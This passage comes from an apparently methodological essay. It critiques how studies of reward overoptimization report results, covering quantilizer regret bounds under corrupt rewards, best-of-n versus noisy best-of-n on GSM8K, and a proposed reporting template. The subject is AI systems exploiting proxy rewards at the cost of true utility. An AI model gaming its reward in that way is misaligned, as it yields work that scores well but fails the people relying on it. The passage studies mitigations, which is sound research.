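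Everitt and colleagues' "worst-case regret" takes the worst case over possible environments but still averages over the agent's random choices. They prove that if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and good states are common enough, a quantilizer's long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step, where the maximum reward is 1. Because of this averaging, a regret of 0.06 could mean that every run loses 6% of the reward, or that one run in 17 loses all of it.

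Standard errors don't measure spread either, since they describe uncertainty about the mean and shrink as the test gets larger. In one of the GSM8K results from Jain and colleagues, best-of-4,096 lowered accuracy by 5.18 with a standard error of 1.23, and the noisy version raised it by 0.32 with a standard error of 0.91. With about 1,000 questions, those standard errors imply standard deviations across questions of roughly 39 and 29. Both designs must therefore have helped a lot on some questions and hurt a lot on others, and the effect varied more with best-of-4,096.

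### A reporting template

A useful report would give the proxy-reward gap and the true-utility gap, each system's inflation, the baseline, the judge, the computation used, the spread and the buyers' score. The table lists these for that GSM8K result, which used Phi-3-Mini as the base model and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model.

| Entry | Best-of-4,096 compared with its noisy version |
|---|---|
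| Proxy-reward gap | **Missing** as a number; the paper only plots proxy rewards |
| True-utility gap | −5.5, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the two errors are independent |
| Inflation of each system | **Missing**; the proxy's scores and correctness have different scales |
| Baseline | Best-of-n at n = 4,096, not at its best n |
| Judge | Known correct answers, scored 1 or 0 |
| Compute | 4,096 candidates per question for both designs |
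| Spread | Standard errors only; lower quantile and average of the worst cases **missing** |
| Buyers' score | **Missing** |

The proxy-reward gap must be positive, and the researchers could report its size by listing the values they plotted. To report the inflation, they would first have to convert each proxy score into an estimated chance that the answer is right. The gridworld experiment by Everitt and colleagues has numbers for both gaps and both inflations because its two rewards share a scale, but it also has no buyers' score.

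Even the true-utility gap needs a clearer unit. Jain and colleagues call it a "percentage lift in accuracy", which could mean percentage points or a percentage of the base model's accuracy. Their tables don't list the base accuracies that would settle which one they mean. If the base model got half the questions right, a gap of 5.5 would be either 5.5 or 2.75 percentage points.

One filled-in template can also mislead if the researchers choose the setting after seeing the results. Jain and colleagues tested 36 combinations of base model, reward model and question set at n = 4,096. The noisy version of best-of-n had higher accuracy than best-of-n in 15 of them, and InferenceTimePessimism did in 24. The gap between best-of-n and its noisy version ranged from −14.6 to +22.1, although many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The researchers also tuned the strength of both mild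 methods on separate questions but left n fixed. If they had tuned n too, best-of-n would probably have had the higher accuracy in a few more combinations. A study with this many settings should fill in the template for each one.
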